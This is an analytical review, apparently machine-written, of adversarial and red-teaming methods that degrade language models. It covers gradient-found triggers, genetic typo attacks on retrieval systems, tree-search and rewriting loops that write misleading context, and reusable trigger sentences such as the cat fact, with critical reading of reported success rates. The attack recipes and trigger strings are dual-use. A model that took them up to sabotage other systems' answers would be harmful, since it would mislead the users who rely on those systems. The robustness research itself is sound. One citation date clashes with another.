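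The search for a three-word trigger starts by placing "the the the" in front of each input in a batch. The program uses the gradient, averaged over the batch, to estimate how each replacement word would change the loss, so a word ranks highly only if it should work across many inputs. The estimate is reliable for small changes, but replacing a word is a large one. The program therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist words, typically 20 per position, and then measures the actual loss for those. It keeps the best and repeats the process with further batches.

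Wallace and colleagues ran the search against a model that judged film reviews and found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded words that express approval or disapproval, so the trigger didn't just state an opinion.

They also attacked models trained on SQuAD. For questions beginning with "where", they fixed "new york" as the wrong answer and searched for words to put around it. The resulting string, called a trigger, made the target model answer "new york" to 46.7% of these questions, compared with 16.9% when they added only "new york". They had built the trigger on 2,000 questions and tested it on others, so the weakness was not specific to particular questions. When they cut each question down to the word "where", the trigger succeeded every time. The model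 evidently chose a phrase that suited the type of question and gave little weight to the rest of the question.

The triggers transferred unevenly to other models. The same "where" trigger succeeded on only 5.9% to 9.4% of questions with three other models. Searching against two copies of the target model, trained from different random starting points, raised the success rate on one of those models from 5.9% to 30.7% but slightly lowered it on another. A trigger for "why" questions worked better on one of the other models than on its original target.

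### Breeding typing errors

A genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines a group of candidates, needs no gradient. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* to replace words in film reviews with near-synonyms. It reversed the model's classification of 97% of the reviews they tried, compared with 52% for a method that chose replacements one after another without a group of candidates.

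In a later example, *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024), Cho, Jeong and colleagues added small typing errors to a document used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, one program, the retriever, finds a document and a language model, the reader, answers from it. Adding typing errors differs from adding a distraction, but it leaves the question unchanged, along with every word of the correct answer in the document.

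They wanted the retriever to prefer the damaged document and the reader to answer wrongly. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, an original document $t$ and a damaged version $t'$, they calculated two ratios:

$$L_{\text{retriever}} = \frac{e^{r(t,q)}}{e^{r(t',q)}} \qquad L_{\text{reader}} = \frac{p(a \mid t', q)}{p(a \mid t, q)}$$

Here $r$ is the retriever's relevance score, and $p$ is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer. The first ratio is below 1 when the damaged document scores as more relevant than the original, and the second is below 1 when the correct answer has become less likely.

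The search starts with a *population* of 25 damaged versions, each with errors in a fifth of its words. An error may be a neighbouring key, shuffled letters, a missing beginning or end, or a common misspelling. In *crossover*, the program takes ten pairs of versions and swaps some of their errors. In *mutation*, it damages some intact words and repairs the same number of damaged ones. In *selection*, it compares old and new versions on both ratios and keeps the best 25 for the next round. Versions that no other version beats on both ratios rank highest, and among these, the ones least like the rest come first, which keeps the population varied. The search ends when the leading version outranks the original document and produces a wrong answer, or after 25 rounds.

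In one case the question was who sang the first line of "We Are the World". The document still named Lionel Richie, Stevie Wonder and the other singers of the first verse, but the reader, a small Llama 2 model, answered "Michael Jackson", whose name appears in the next sentence.

Cho and colleagues report success in at least about 70% of cases for every combination of two retrievers and five readers. They count an attack as successful if both ratios fall below 1, but a model can still give the correct answer after it has become less likely. The readers had answered all the test questions correctly from the original documents. After the attack, an average of 67% of their answers still matched the correct one exactly, and 85% still contained it. With Mistral-7b as the reader, only about 65% matched exactly but about 96% contained the correct answer, so most of the inexact matches just had extra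 words around it. On average, the errors therefore removed the correct answer from roughly one response in seven, far fewer than the success figure suggests.

HotFlip, which uses gradients, reduced accuracy more than the genetic search in a comparison on one dataset. When HotFlip replaced words to mislead the retriever, 59.6% of answers still matched exactly, compared with 70.1% under the genetic search. But Cho and colleagues could not run HotFlip on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, because its parameters are not public. They could run the genetic search on it, and between 84% and 88% of its answers still matched exactly.

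### Unnatural text and closed models

By this point, two problems made it hard to use such searches to test newer language models. One was that the searches tended to produce nonsensical text, because the gradient methods pick each word for its effect on the loss, regardless of grammar. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical phrases to updating the words of a trigger separately, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that people can easily detect meaningless strings. A failure on such a string is real, but it gives little indication of how the model would handle an ordinary document with an irrelevant paragraph. Requiring natural text was not a simple solution either, as HotFlip's 41 examples show.

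The other problem was access. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so an outsider cannot calculate a gradient. A tester can search against an open model and hope the results also work on a closed one, but the triggers for SQuAD transferred erratically. AddAny and both genetic searches don't need gradients, but they rely on probabilities or confidence scores, which an interface may not provide either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) still criticizes attacks on retrieval systems on both counts, because some produce unnatural text that filters can catch and others assume access to a retriever's internals.

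Researchers first added neural networks that generate text to older methods. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) uses a neural network to rewrite text in the mutation step of a genetic algorithm. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025), a small open language model writes misleading passages, and a second stage optimises individual words.

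A capable language model can also write the whole distraction from an instruction and revise it using only the target model's answers. This replaces AddSent's 50 rules and the five people who corrected its grammar. The distraction must still be checked to make sure it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Three people did this for AddSent, while Huang and colleagues used a language model for this step too.

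## How does tree search build a distraction?

The tree-search method of Huang and colleagues starts from a multiple-choice question. For each wrong option, the writer model composes one sentence that hints at it, producing several versions of the question. A program gives each version to the target model five times, picks the one that seems closest to making the model fail, and has the writer model extend it with more sentences. The versions form a tree, with the original question at the root and one more added sentence at each level.

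The algorithm and figures here come from the first version of the paper, which Wang and colleagues posted in February 2025. In the final version, published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they report an average performance drop of over 45%.

### The optimisation problem

For a question $q$ and a distraction $d$, Huang and colleagues want to solve

$$\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on } q+d\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(q,\,q+d)=1, \quad \frac{\text{len}(q+d)}{\text{len}(q)} \le \lambda$$

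Here $M$ is the target model and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the questions in a dataset, each of which gets its own distraction. $S$ equals 1 if the checking model finds no change in the question's meaning, and $\lambda$ is the length limit of 10. Neither condition excludes misleading context.

There are too many possible texts within the length limit to try them all, so the tree search looks for good distractions but may not find the best one. It requires only the target model's answers, so the researchers could run it against closed models such as GPT-4o.

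### Writing and checking a sentence

Extending a version produces one candidate for each wrong option, so a question with four options gets three candidates at a time. The writer model's prompt contains the question and one wrong option, labeled the "alternate option". The hint must not refer to that option openly, call any option wrong or contradict the correct answer. The researchers' formula for this step includes the correct answer as an input to the writer model, but their printed prompt has no place for it. If the prompt was used as printed, the writer model would have to infer the correct answer to avoid contradicting it.

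A branch can hint at the same wrong option several times. For the question "What is the best medicine?", the correct option was that it depends on the condition. Before the question, the search added a sentence about the relief that the passage of days can bring, and after it, a sentence about patience and natural recovery. GPT-4o had answered the original question correctly but now chose "Time is the best medicine". A branch can also combine hints at different options. In the Stonehenge example, one sentence suits "car engines", and the other, about fermentation, seems aimed at "alcohol".

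The program then checks each candidate's meaning and length. It compares the candidate with the original question rather than the version it extends, so small shifts in meaning should not add up to a large one undetected. The paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on what happens when a candidate fails. According to the text, the writer model tries again, but in the algorithm the program discards the candidate. This difference affects how many attempts a question receives.

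### Choosing which version to extend

For each candidate that passes, the program computes the success rate $r$ from the target model's five answers. If $r$ is zero, the candidate goes on a list of successful distractions. Otherwise it receives a value:

$$V = \frac{e^{\,2/r}}{\text{depth}}$$

Depth is the candidate's level in the tree. The general formula has two adjustable constants, which the researchers set to 2 (the number above $r$) and 1 (the power of the depth). Candidates wait in a *priority queue*, a list from which the program always takes the item with the highest value. With the first added sentence counted as depth 1, the values are as follows:

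| Success rate | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 148 | 74 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 11,013 | 7,342 | 4,405 |

The queue uses only the candidates' ranking, so the huge value for a success rate of 0.2 just puts that candidate first. At equal depth, any formula that rises as $r$ falls would give the same order. The exponential matters only when the program compares a candidate that has a lower success rate with one that is shallower in the tree.

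Depth can change the order mainly when success rates are high and close together. A version at depth 2 that the model answers correctly four times out of five has a value of 6.1, so it ranks below a version at depth 1 that the model always answers correctly, which has a value of 7.4. At lower success rates, the depth penalty has almost no influence. A version at depth 5 with a success rate of 0.4 still outranks one at depth 1 with 0.6. A version with a success rate of 0.2 would have to be about 148 levels deeper than one at depth 1 with 0.4 to rank below it. When success rates are equal, the shallower version goes first.

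As printed, the algorithm puts all of a dataset's questions in one queue. It therefore works first on those the target model has already started to get wrong, and returns later to those the model always answers correctly.

Many projects that combine language models with search use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead. This method tracks the results below each branch. It usually follows branches with good results but sometimes tries a neglected one in case the early results were misleading. Huang and colleagues considered this balance unnecessary because the number of wrong options fixes the width of their tree. They also wanted to avoid the extra computation.

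The argument about width is weak. The number of wrong options determines how many candidates each extension produces, but the program must still choose which version to extend next, and five answers are a noisy basis for that choice. If the target model answers a version correctly 80% of the time, all five answers will be correct in about a third of cases, and the version will look no more promising than one that never causes an error. Monte Carlo tree search can return to such a version and revise its estimate, but this program never updates a value after calculating it. The argument about cost is better, because the order in which the program extends versions seems to have made little difference to the results.

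### When a branch ends

The program stops adding sentences to a version of the question once the target model fails on it all five times, but it can continue with the other versions. It also has three rules for abandoning a branch early.

One rule is meant to prevent a single branch from filling the list with similar distractions. If more than three candidates from the same extension succeed, the program keeps the top three and ends the branch. The rule never applies to a question with four options, because each extension then produces only three candidates. The questions that the researchers show from OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, have four options. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, has five, so the rule applies there only if all four candidates succeed. It is also unclear how the program would choose the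 top three, because the researchers rank candidates by value, and the formula for value divides by the model's success rate, which is zero for every successful candidate.

Another rule ends a branch if the target model answers all the new candidates correctly every time. This saves money on questions where hints seem to have no effect. It also prevents the search from finding any distraction that would work only after two or more harmless-looking sentences.

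Under the last rule, the program gives up on a branch if the lowest success rate at each level keeps rising as the tree grows, for example from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8, because the extra sentences then seem to be making the model more reliable. The researchers do not say over how many levels the rate must rise.

The algorithm has no search budget. It runs until the queue is empty, which happens only because of these rules, the successes and the length limit.

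### A small tree

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "In 2017, how many people died from terrorism globally?" The correct answer is 26,000, and the other options are 2,600, 260,000 and 260. The successful distraction consists of one sentence about an earthquake that caused thousands of casualties and another about a drop in terrorist incidents in Southeast Asia. With this text added, the target model answers 2,600.

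The tree below shows how a search could have arrived at those two sentences. Its success rates and rejected candidates are invented because the researchers do not report them for this question. The assignment of each sentence to an option is also invented.

| Candidate | Options hinted at | Depth | Success rate | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the earthquake) | 2,600 | 1 | 0.6 | 28.0 | joins the queue |
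| B | 260,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 12.2 | joins the queue |
| C | 260 | 1 | – | – | fails the meaning check |
| A1 | 2,600 twice | 2 | 0.8 | 6.1 | joins the queue |
| A2 | 2,600, then 260,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | joins the queue |
| A3 (the earthquake and Southeast Asia) | 2,600, then 260 | 2 | 0 | – | success |
| B1, B2, B3 | 260,000, then each wrong option | 2 | 1.0 each | – | branch ends |

The target model answers the original question correctly all five times, so the program extends the question and generates candidates A, B and C. The checking model rejects C because it states that attacks in 2017 killed about 260 people, which contradicts the correct answer. A has the highest value, so the program extends it next. Each new candidate keeps the earthquake sentence and adds another. The target model answers A3 incorrectly all five times, so the program adds A3 to the list of successes. It does not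 matter whether the model chose 2,600 or 260, because the success rate counts only correct answers.

B now has the highest value in the queue. The target model answers all three of its extensions correctly every time, so the program ends that branch and moves on to A1. By this point, the writer model has composed nine sentences and the checking model has judged nine candidates. The target model has given 45 answers, five to the original question and 40 to the eight candidates that passed.

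The successful version has 35 words, compared with nine in the original question. The length limit is 90 words, which leaves room for about four more sentences of the same length.

### The temperature of the five answers

The success rate can guide the search only if it takes values between 0 and 1. At a temperature near zero, nearly every success rate would be exactly 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001 only in their "evaluation phase" and 0.7 in their "perturbation generation phase". They don't specify which temperature they used for the five answers, which are part of generating distractions but are used to evaluate candidates.

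If the setting was 0.001, the search would work very differently from the description. Every candidate in the queue would have a success rate of 1, so only depth would affect the order. The rule that ends a branch when all the new candidates fail would also determine almost every outcome at the first step. In the small tree, the target model would probably answer A and B correctly all five times, since the correct answer is still the most likely for both. The program would then abandon the question without trying the sentence about Southeast Asia. It could reach deeper levels only on questions where one of the first hints had already succeeded.

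Two results suggest that the success rates were not so extreme. The researchers say many distractions needed several steps to work, which makes more sense if the earlier steps weakened the model's performance without making it fail every time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also answered 18.5% of the questions correctly when tested on distractions found by searching against it. That score should have been close to zero if the test contained only questions that the model had failed five times in a row at near-zero temperature. But the test may also have included versions that the model had not failed every time, so neither result is conclusive.

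A higher temperature would give the search more information at the price of more successes by chance.

### Choosing questions in advance

Some questions, such as "What is the highest mountain in the world?", are so easy that no distraction is likely to mislead the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that a search without a filter uses about 37% of its computation on such questions. They therefore trained a classifier to predict from a question's text whether the search would succeed on it. The program drops any question whose predicted probability of success is below 0.5.

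The training data came from an earlier search on 1,200 questions, in which GPT-4o-mini both wrote the distractions and was tested on them. The researchers labelled each question by whether the search had found at least one successful distraction for it. They trained several small models on 1,080 of the questions to predict this label and tested them on the other 120. They also prompted models without this training to make the same prediction.

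A filter can go wrong by accepting a question that the search cannot break or by discarding one that it can. *Precision* is the share of accepted questions that the search can break, and *recall* is the share of breakable questions that the filter accepts. The researchers combined them in a score that gives more weight to precision, because each wrongly accepted question costs a whole search:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

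The best filter was a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a precision of 0.812, a recall of 0.836 and a combined score of 0.816. Accepting every question gives a precision of 0.558 and a combined score of 0.612. GPT-4o, the best untrained model, had a precision of 0.685. Two small Qwen models did slightly worse than accepting every question, with precisions of 0.534 and 0.526.

These figures fit the following counts for the 120 test questions:

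| | Search can break it | Search cannot break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 56 | 13 | 69 |
| Filter discards | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Total | 67 | 53 | 120 |

The filter reduces the number of searches by more than 40%, and a larger share of the remaining searches succeed, but it misses 11 of the 67 breakable questions.

A filter trained on one model's failures also worked for others, because models tend to fail on the same questions. For any two models compared, about 82% of the questions were breakable for both or for neither. A filter trained on GPT-4o-mini's results raised the share of questions broken in four larger models from 53–59% to 72–79%.

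In a separate comparison, the team ran the search on 100 randomly chosen questions and on 100 that the filter had accepted:

| | Random questions | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 3.69 million | 3.81 million |
| Output tokens | 1.48 million | 1.57 million |
| Successfully altered questions | 175 | 236 |
| Share of questions broken | 59% | 82% |
| Reported cost per success | $0.0082 | $0.0064 |

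The two searches cost about the same in total, roughly $1.44 and $1.51, but more of the searches succeeded with the filter, which lowered the cost per success by about 22%. The filter's training labels required a search on 1,200 questions, which the researchers had already run for another experiment.

There are more successes than original questions, so the count must include several versions of some questions. If the search broke 59 of the 100 random questions, it found almost three successful versions of each. The cost per original question broken would then be about 2.4 cents without the filter and 1.8 cents with it. Either way, the search is cheap enough to run on thousands of questions.

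The rate rises from 59% to 82% because the filter removes questions on which the target model is robust. The writer model, prompt and search are the same in both cases, so the increase is not evidence of better distractions. Only the 59% rate describes a random selection of questions from the datasets.

The 59% success figure may also include questions that the model could not answer in the first place. If the target model gets all five answers to an unaltered question wrong, the printed algorithm adds that question directly to the list of successes. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 79% accuracy on the original questions across the four datasets, so there would be many such cases. The researchers do not say whether the 59% includes them.

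### Where in the tree the successes were

Most of the successful distractions were only a few sentences long. About 85% on CommonsenseQA and 80% on OpenbookQA were in the first three levels of the tree. On MMLU, nearly 30% were at the fifth level or deeper. The researchers suggest that questions on specialised subjects need more elaborate, layered distractions. They don't discuss depth figures for TruthfulQA, their fourth dataset.

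The length limit may explain part of the difference. For the five-word Stonehenge question, it left room for only two added sentences of about 20 words each, so the search could hardly have reached the fifth level. A 16-word MMLU question about how the relationship between president and Congress developed under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton left room for seven such sentences.

The length figures support this explanation. On OpenbookQA, about 70% of the altered questions were more than five times as long as the originals, while on MMLU nearly half were at most three times as long. MMLU had more of the deep distractions but smaller relative increases in length, which suggests that its original questions were much longer.

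The order of the search also favours distractions with few added sentences. The program must test a version with one added sentence before it can test the versions that extend it, and it never extends a version that has already succeeded. Some sentences in a longer distraction may contribute nothing, since the program never removes a sentence to check whether the distraction still works.

### How much the guidance adds

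To measure the effect of the value function, Huang and colleagues removed one part of it at a time and counted the questions that the search could still break:

| Value function | Questions broken |
|---|---|
| Complete | 59% |
| Without depth | 57% |
| Without the success rate | 53% |

The figures show that both parts have small effects at most, although the paper concludes that they significantly improve the search. Without the success rate, the program takes shallow versions first, regardless of how close each one came to making the model fail. It still broke 53% of the questions, about nine-tenths as many as the complete method.

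Even the six-point difference may be due to chance. The researchers do not report how many questions they used in this experiment. The cost comparison used 100 for each version of the search. If this experiment did too, and each version had its own random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. Using the same questions for every version would reduce the uncertainty, but the writer model's sentences would still vary between runs.

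Given how the algorithm works, one would expect a small effect. If the program continues until the queue is empty, it eventually extends every version that the stopping rules leave in place, whatever the order. In the small tree, the program with the complete value function finds the successful distraction, A3, after extending the original question and A. Without the success rate, A and B are tied, so the program might extend B first and reach A3 one step later. The order can change the final result only if the program stops early for some unstated reason or if the order affects which branches the rules cut off.

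The researchers describe changing only the value function in this experiment, so the target model's answers presumably still determined which candidates counted as successes and which branches the program abandoned. They did not compare the search with one that tried the same number of candidates in random order, a comparison that would have isolated the benefit of choosing where to extend the tree.

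The evidence therefore suggests that the method works mostly through repetition. The writer model produces one hint after another aimed at every wrong option, adding each to the earlier hints, and the program keeps any combination that makes the target model fail. If each answer takes 200 tokens, the output in the cost comparison would correspond to at most about 15 candidates per question. The researchers also tried a single prompt without search, which gives the target model far fewer chances to fail.

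The design also limits how much guidance could help. The program uses the target model's answers to help decide which version to extend, but never passes them to the writer model. The writer model's prompt has the same instructions at every level and contains only the question and a wrong option. It doesn't show which earlier sentences had an effect or how the target model reasoned about them.

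## How do rewriting loops and reusable trigger sentences work?

The tree search does not give the writer model feedback on how its sentences affected the target model. Other automated methods from 2025 do, so that the writer model can learn from failed attempts. MASTER rewrites a whole question until one target model gets it wrong. CatAttack uses a similar loop to find sentences that work on any mathematics problem, and in a medical test, a program chooses a new kind of change after each answer. These loops derive from methods for getting models to produce forbidden output.

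### Rewriting the whole question

In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present MASTER (Math Stress Tester), which is modeled on the way software engineers put programs under stress to find their faults. It consists of a writer model, a target model and a *verifier*, which is a language model that judges each attempt. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both writer and verifier.

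The writer model receives the question, its correct answer and instructions to rewrite the question so that other models are more likely to answer wrongly, while keeping the core meaning and the answer the same. It can reorder the facts, rephrase them or add new details, as long as the additions suit the topic and the text stays clear. Before each new version, it writes a few sentences about what to change and why.

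The target model answers the new version once, at a temperature of 0. The verifier then compares the new question with the original and the target's answer with the correct one, and gives one of four verdicts:

| | Answer matches the original answer | Answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning unchanged | C | D |
| Core meaning changed | B | A |

Only D counts as a success for the search. Under verdict A the target's answer is also different, but so is the question, so the target may have made no mistake. The writer model receives the verdict as feedback. C means that its version was fair but too easy, and A or B means that the change went too far.

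Each attempt becomes part of a conversation that the writer model reads before it tries again. Let $x$ be the original question, $a$ its correct answer, and $R$, $T$ and $V$ the writer, target and verifier. The conversation $C_0$ starts with $x$ and $a$. In round $k$,

$$x'_k = R(x, C_{k-1}), \qquad a'_k = T(x'_k), \qquad v_k = V(x, a, x'_k, a'_k)$$

and the program adds the new question $x'_k$, the answer $a'_k$ and the verdict $v_k$ to the conversation to make $C_k$.

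The program runs five of these conversations, or *streams*, in parallel, each with up to three rounds, so it tries at most 15 versions per question. The streams do not share results, but they differ because the writer model samples at a temperature of 1. The program stops all the streams as soon as one gets verdict D.

Jia and Liang needed about 50 rules to write their decoy sentences in 2017. Hou and colleagues tested whether rules would still help by giving the writer model a list of 14 techniques, such as spelling errors, synonyms and irrelevant details. If anything, the list made the search slightly worse. With the list, the search made Llama-3-8B fail on 56% of the questions it had answered correctly before, compared with 64% without it.

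### A grocery bill in three rounds

Hou and colleagues show how one question changed from round to round. In it, Marie orders a chicken meal for $12, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each. She pays $50. The other items cost $33, which leaves $17 for pizza, so she ordered two boxes.

In the first round, the writer model changed only the order of the items and the phrasing. The target model answered correctly, and the verdict was C.

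In the second round, the writer model added two bottles of water at $0.50 each and a discount of $2. The discount was apparently supposed to cancel the cost of the water, but the water costs only $1. Marie would now have $18 to spend on pizza, which does not buy a whole number of boxes. The target model answered one box, and the verifier gave verdict A because the problem had changed.

The third version corrected this mistake. Marie picks up three bottles of water at $0.75 each but returns them before she pays, and the question includes an instruction to ignore them, so the correct answer is again two boxes. The target model answered five, and the search ended with verdict D.

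The target model's error came from two mistakes. It added $2.25 for the water to the cost of the other items, under the heading "Total cost without water bottles", and Hou and colleagues attribute the error to this. But it then subtracted only the $2.25 from the $50 and allotted all the rest to pizza, leaving out the chicken, milk and apples. The first mistake alone would have left $14.75, enough for one box.

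### Results by model

The main test used two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MATH-500, which has 500 harder problems. The researchers drew 300 GSM8K questions that each model had answered correctly and used all of the MATH-500 questions that it had answered correctly. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and the share of its correct answers that the search turned into wrong ones.

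| Target model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K broken | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45% | 94% | 30% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% | 78% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 64% | 29% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83% | 62% | 83% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92% | 47% | 82% | 46% |

Accuracy after the search is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of questions that survived. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, this is 92.3% × 52.7%, or about 49%. As with any search, this figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

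Larger models and models that solved more of the original questions generally went on to fail a smaller share of the questions they had solved. With the same writer model, the search made three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters fail between 22% and 27% of the GSM8K questions they had solved. Replacing the writer with GPT-4o raised the rate from 25% to 35% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 27% to 29% for Qwen2.5-72B.

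Repeated attempts inflate these rates to some extent, because a model asked the original question over and over also gives many wrong answers, as Hou and colleagues found in a control experiment. They also set a limit of 1,024 tokens in the main tests. If this limit applied to the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, some of its failures may be answers that were cut off.

For a harder test, the researchers used the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, with GPT-5 as writer and verifier and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The search found contexts that made even the strongest of the three models tested, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, fail 23% of the problems it had previously solved. The figure was 50% for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B and 60% for Qwen3-32B. The exam has only 30 problems across its two papers, so these percentages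 correspond to 6 of 26, 12 of 24 and 9 of 15, and the difference between DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B could easily be chance.

Outside mathematics, Hou and colleagues rewrote questions from three multiple-choice tests without changing the answer options. They used the school computer science questions from MMLU and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version, and 300 questions from CommonsenseQA. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong after the search rewrote the questions.

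| Target model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 92% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 82% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32% | 71% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34% | 55% | 66% |

Some of these figures rest on very few questions. Llama-3.2-1B had solved only 13 of the 62 MMLU-Pro questions, and the search made it fail 12 of those. A weak model also gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and almost any change of wording can turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer. Guessing does not explain the DeepSeek model's result on CommonsenseQA. That model had solved 79% of the original questions, slightly more than Llama-3-8B, but then failed twice as large a share of them.

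Rewriting can cause a model to answer incorrectly even when the added text is relevant. One MMLU question asks for the result of "x << 3" in Python when x is 1. The operator shifts the number's binary digits three places to the left, so the answer is 8. The writer model added a true explanation that the shift multiplies the number by 2 raised to the power of the shift count, which here gives 1 × 2³ = 8. The target model had answered the original question correctly, but it chose 16 after the rewrite.

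### Three sentences for any mathematics problem

MASTER has to start again with every question, whereas CatAttack, the method in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), looks for sentences that can be added to any mathematics problem. Wallace and colleagues had the same aim for their triggers in 2019, but their search needed gradients and produced strings such as "zoning tapping fiennes". CatAttack needs only the target model's answers, and its triggers are ordinary sentences. The figures below come from the first version of the paper (March 2025), which Rajeev and colleagues revised in July.

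The researchers wanted to test reasoning models, especially DeepSeek-R1. Searching against such a model directly is slow and expensive because it reasons at length, so they searched against DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model from the same company that does not reason in this way. They call DeepSeek-V3 the "proxy target". It is different from the proxy model in the tree search, which writes the distractions.

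The writer model, GPT-4o, could add text before or after the problem but could not change the problem. Like MASTER's writer, it received its earlier versions, the answers to them and their scores. It also criticised and corrected each new version before the stand-in model received it. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one, and the loop stopped at the first wrong answer or after 20 attempts.

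The number of usable examples shrank at every stage:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Mathematics questions sampled | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 answers correctly without added text | 1,618 |
| The search makes DeepSeek-V3 fail | 574 |
| The same text makes DeepSeek-R1 fail | 114 |
| People judge the meaning unchanged | about 68 |
| People confirm that DeepSeek-R1's answer is wrong | about 55 |

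The last two counts follow from the reported shares of 60% and 80%. By these counts, about half of R1's apparent failures were not failures caused by harmless text. The same may be true of some of the remaining 55, because the researchers had checked that V3 could solve the original questions, but not that R1 could.

Rajeev and colleagues selected three sentences from the successful examples, choosing ones that did not depend on a particular problem. They ran 225 problems from nine sources several times, with and without each sentence added, on R1 and on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output. The table shows how many times higher the error rate was with the added sentence.

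| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The method is named after the cat sentence. The researchers claim in their abstract that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But if the results are in the same order as the paper's list of triggers, as the table above assumes, it had no effect on R1 and raised the other model's error rate by only about a quarter.

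The error rates were low. R1's rose from 1.50% with nothing added to 4.50% for the three sentences combined, a difference of about seven problems out of 225. The distilled model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.00%.

Even this increase is doubtful evidence. The combined figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the rate without additions is the error rate of a single attempt, three attempts with sentences that had no effect at all could produce a combined rate of

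$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

for R1 and about 8.2% for the distilled model. Both are very close to the reported figures. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and since real errors cluster on the hardest problems, chance alone would probably produce a smaller increase. The results for single sentences are therefore more informative than the combined ones, and the largest of them is a doubling from a very low rate.

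Trigger sentences may also make a model's answers longer. The next table shows how often the answer to a problem with a trigger was longer, by a given factor, than the answer to the original problem.

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
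| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Longer answers cost more and take more time, even when they are correct. But a reasoning model's answers to the same problem also vary in length from run to run. Rajeev and colleagues give no figures for this variation, so we don't know how much of the extra length comes from the triggers.

A trigger can change both the length of a model's response and its answer. On a geometry problem about the length of one side of a triangle, R1 correctly answered 61 in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 at the end, it used 16,420 tokens. It made an early error, found that its results contradicted each other, and settled on 175 because the problem "suggests" an answer near that number. This trigger is misleading context because it suggests a specific wrong answer. The sentences about savings and cats are irrelevant to most problems, although advice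 to save 20% could be mistaken for a relevant fact in a problem about money.

### Tests that adapt to each medical model

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) allows much larger changes. It uses a form of *red-teaming*, which means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. The journal *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026, according to MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich.

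The researchers began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Sixteen models had a median accuracy of 86%. The median fell to 80% when the instructions stated that more than one option could be correct, and the researchers kept that wording for all later tests. For each model, they then sampled 100 questions it had answered correctly.

A language model that they call the orchestrator had up to five rounds to make the target fail on each question. After every answer, it read the whole exchange and chose one or more of six permitted changes:

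- answer negation
- question inversion
- distractor expansion
- narrative distraction
- cognitive bait
- physiological impossibility

The orchestrator could combine or intensify these changes but could not invent others. If a model resisted one kind of change, the orchestrator could switch to another, so different models faced different tests.

The median failure rate was 94%. Open models failed on 98% of the questions and proprietary ones on 86.7%, while the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. Nearly all the models failed within three rounds.

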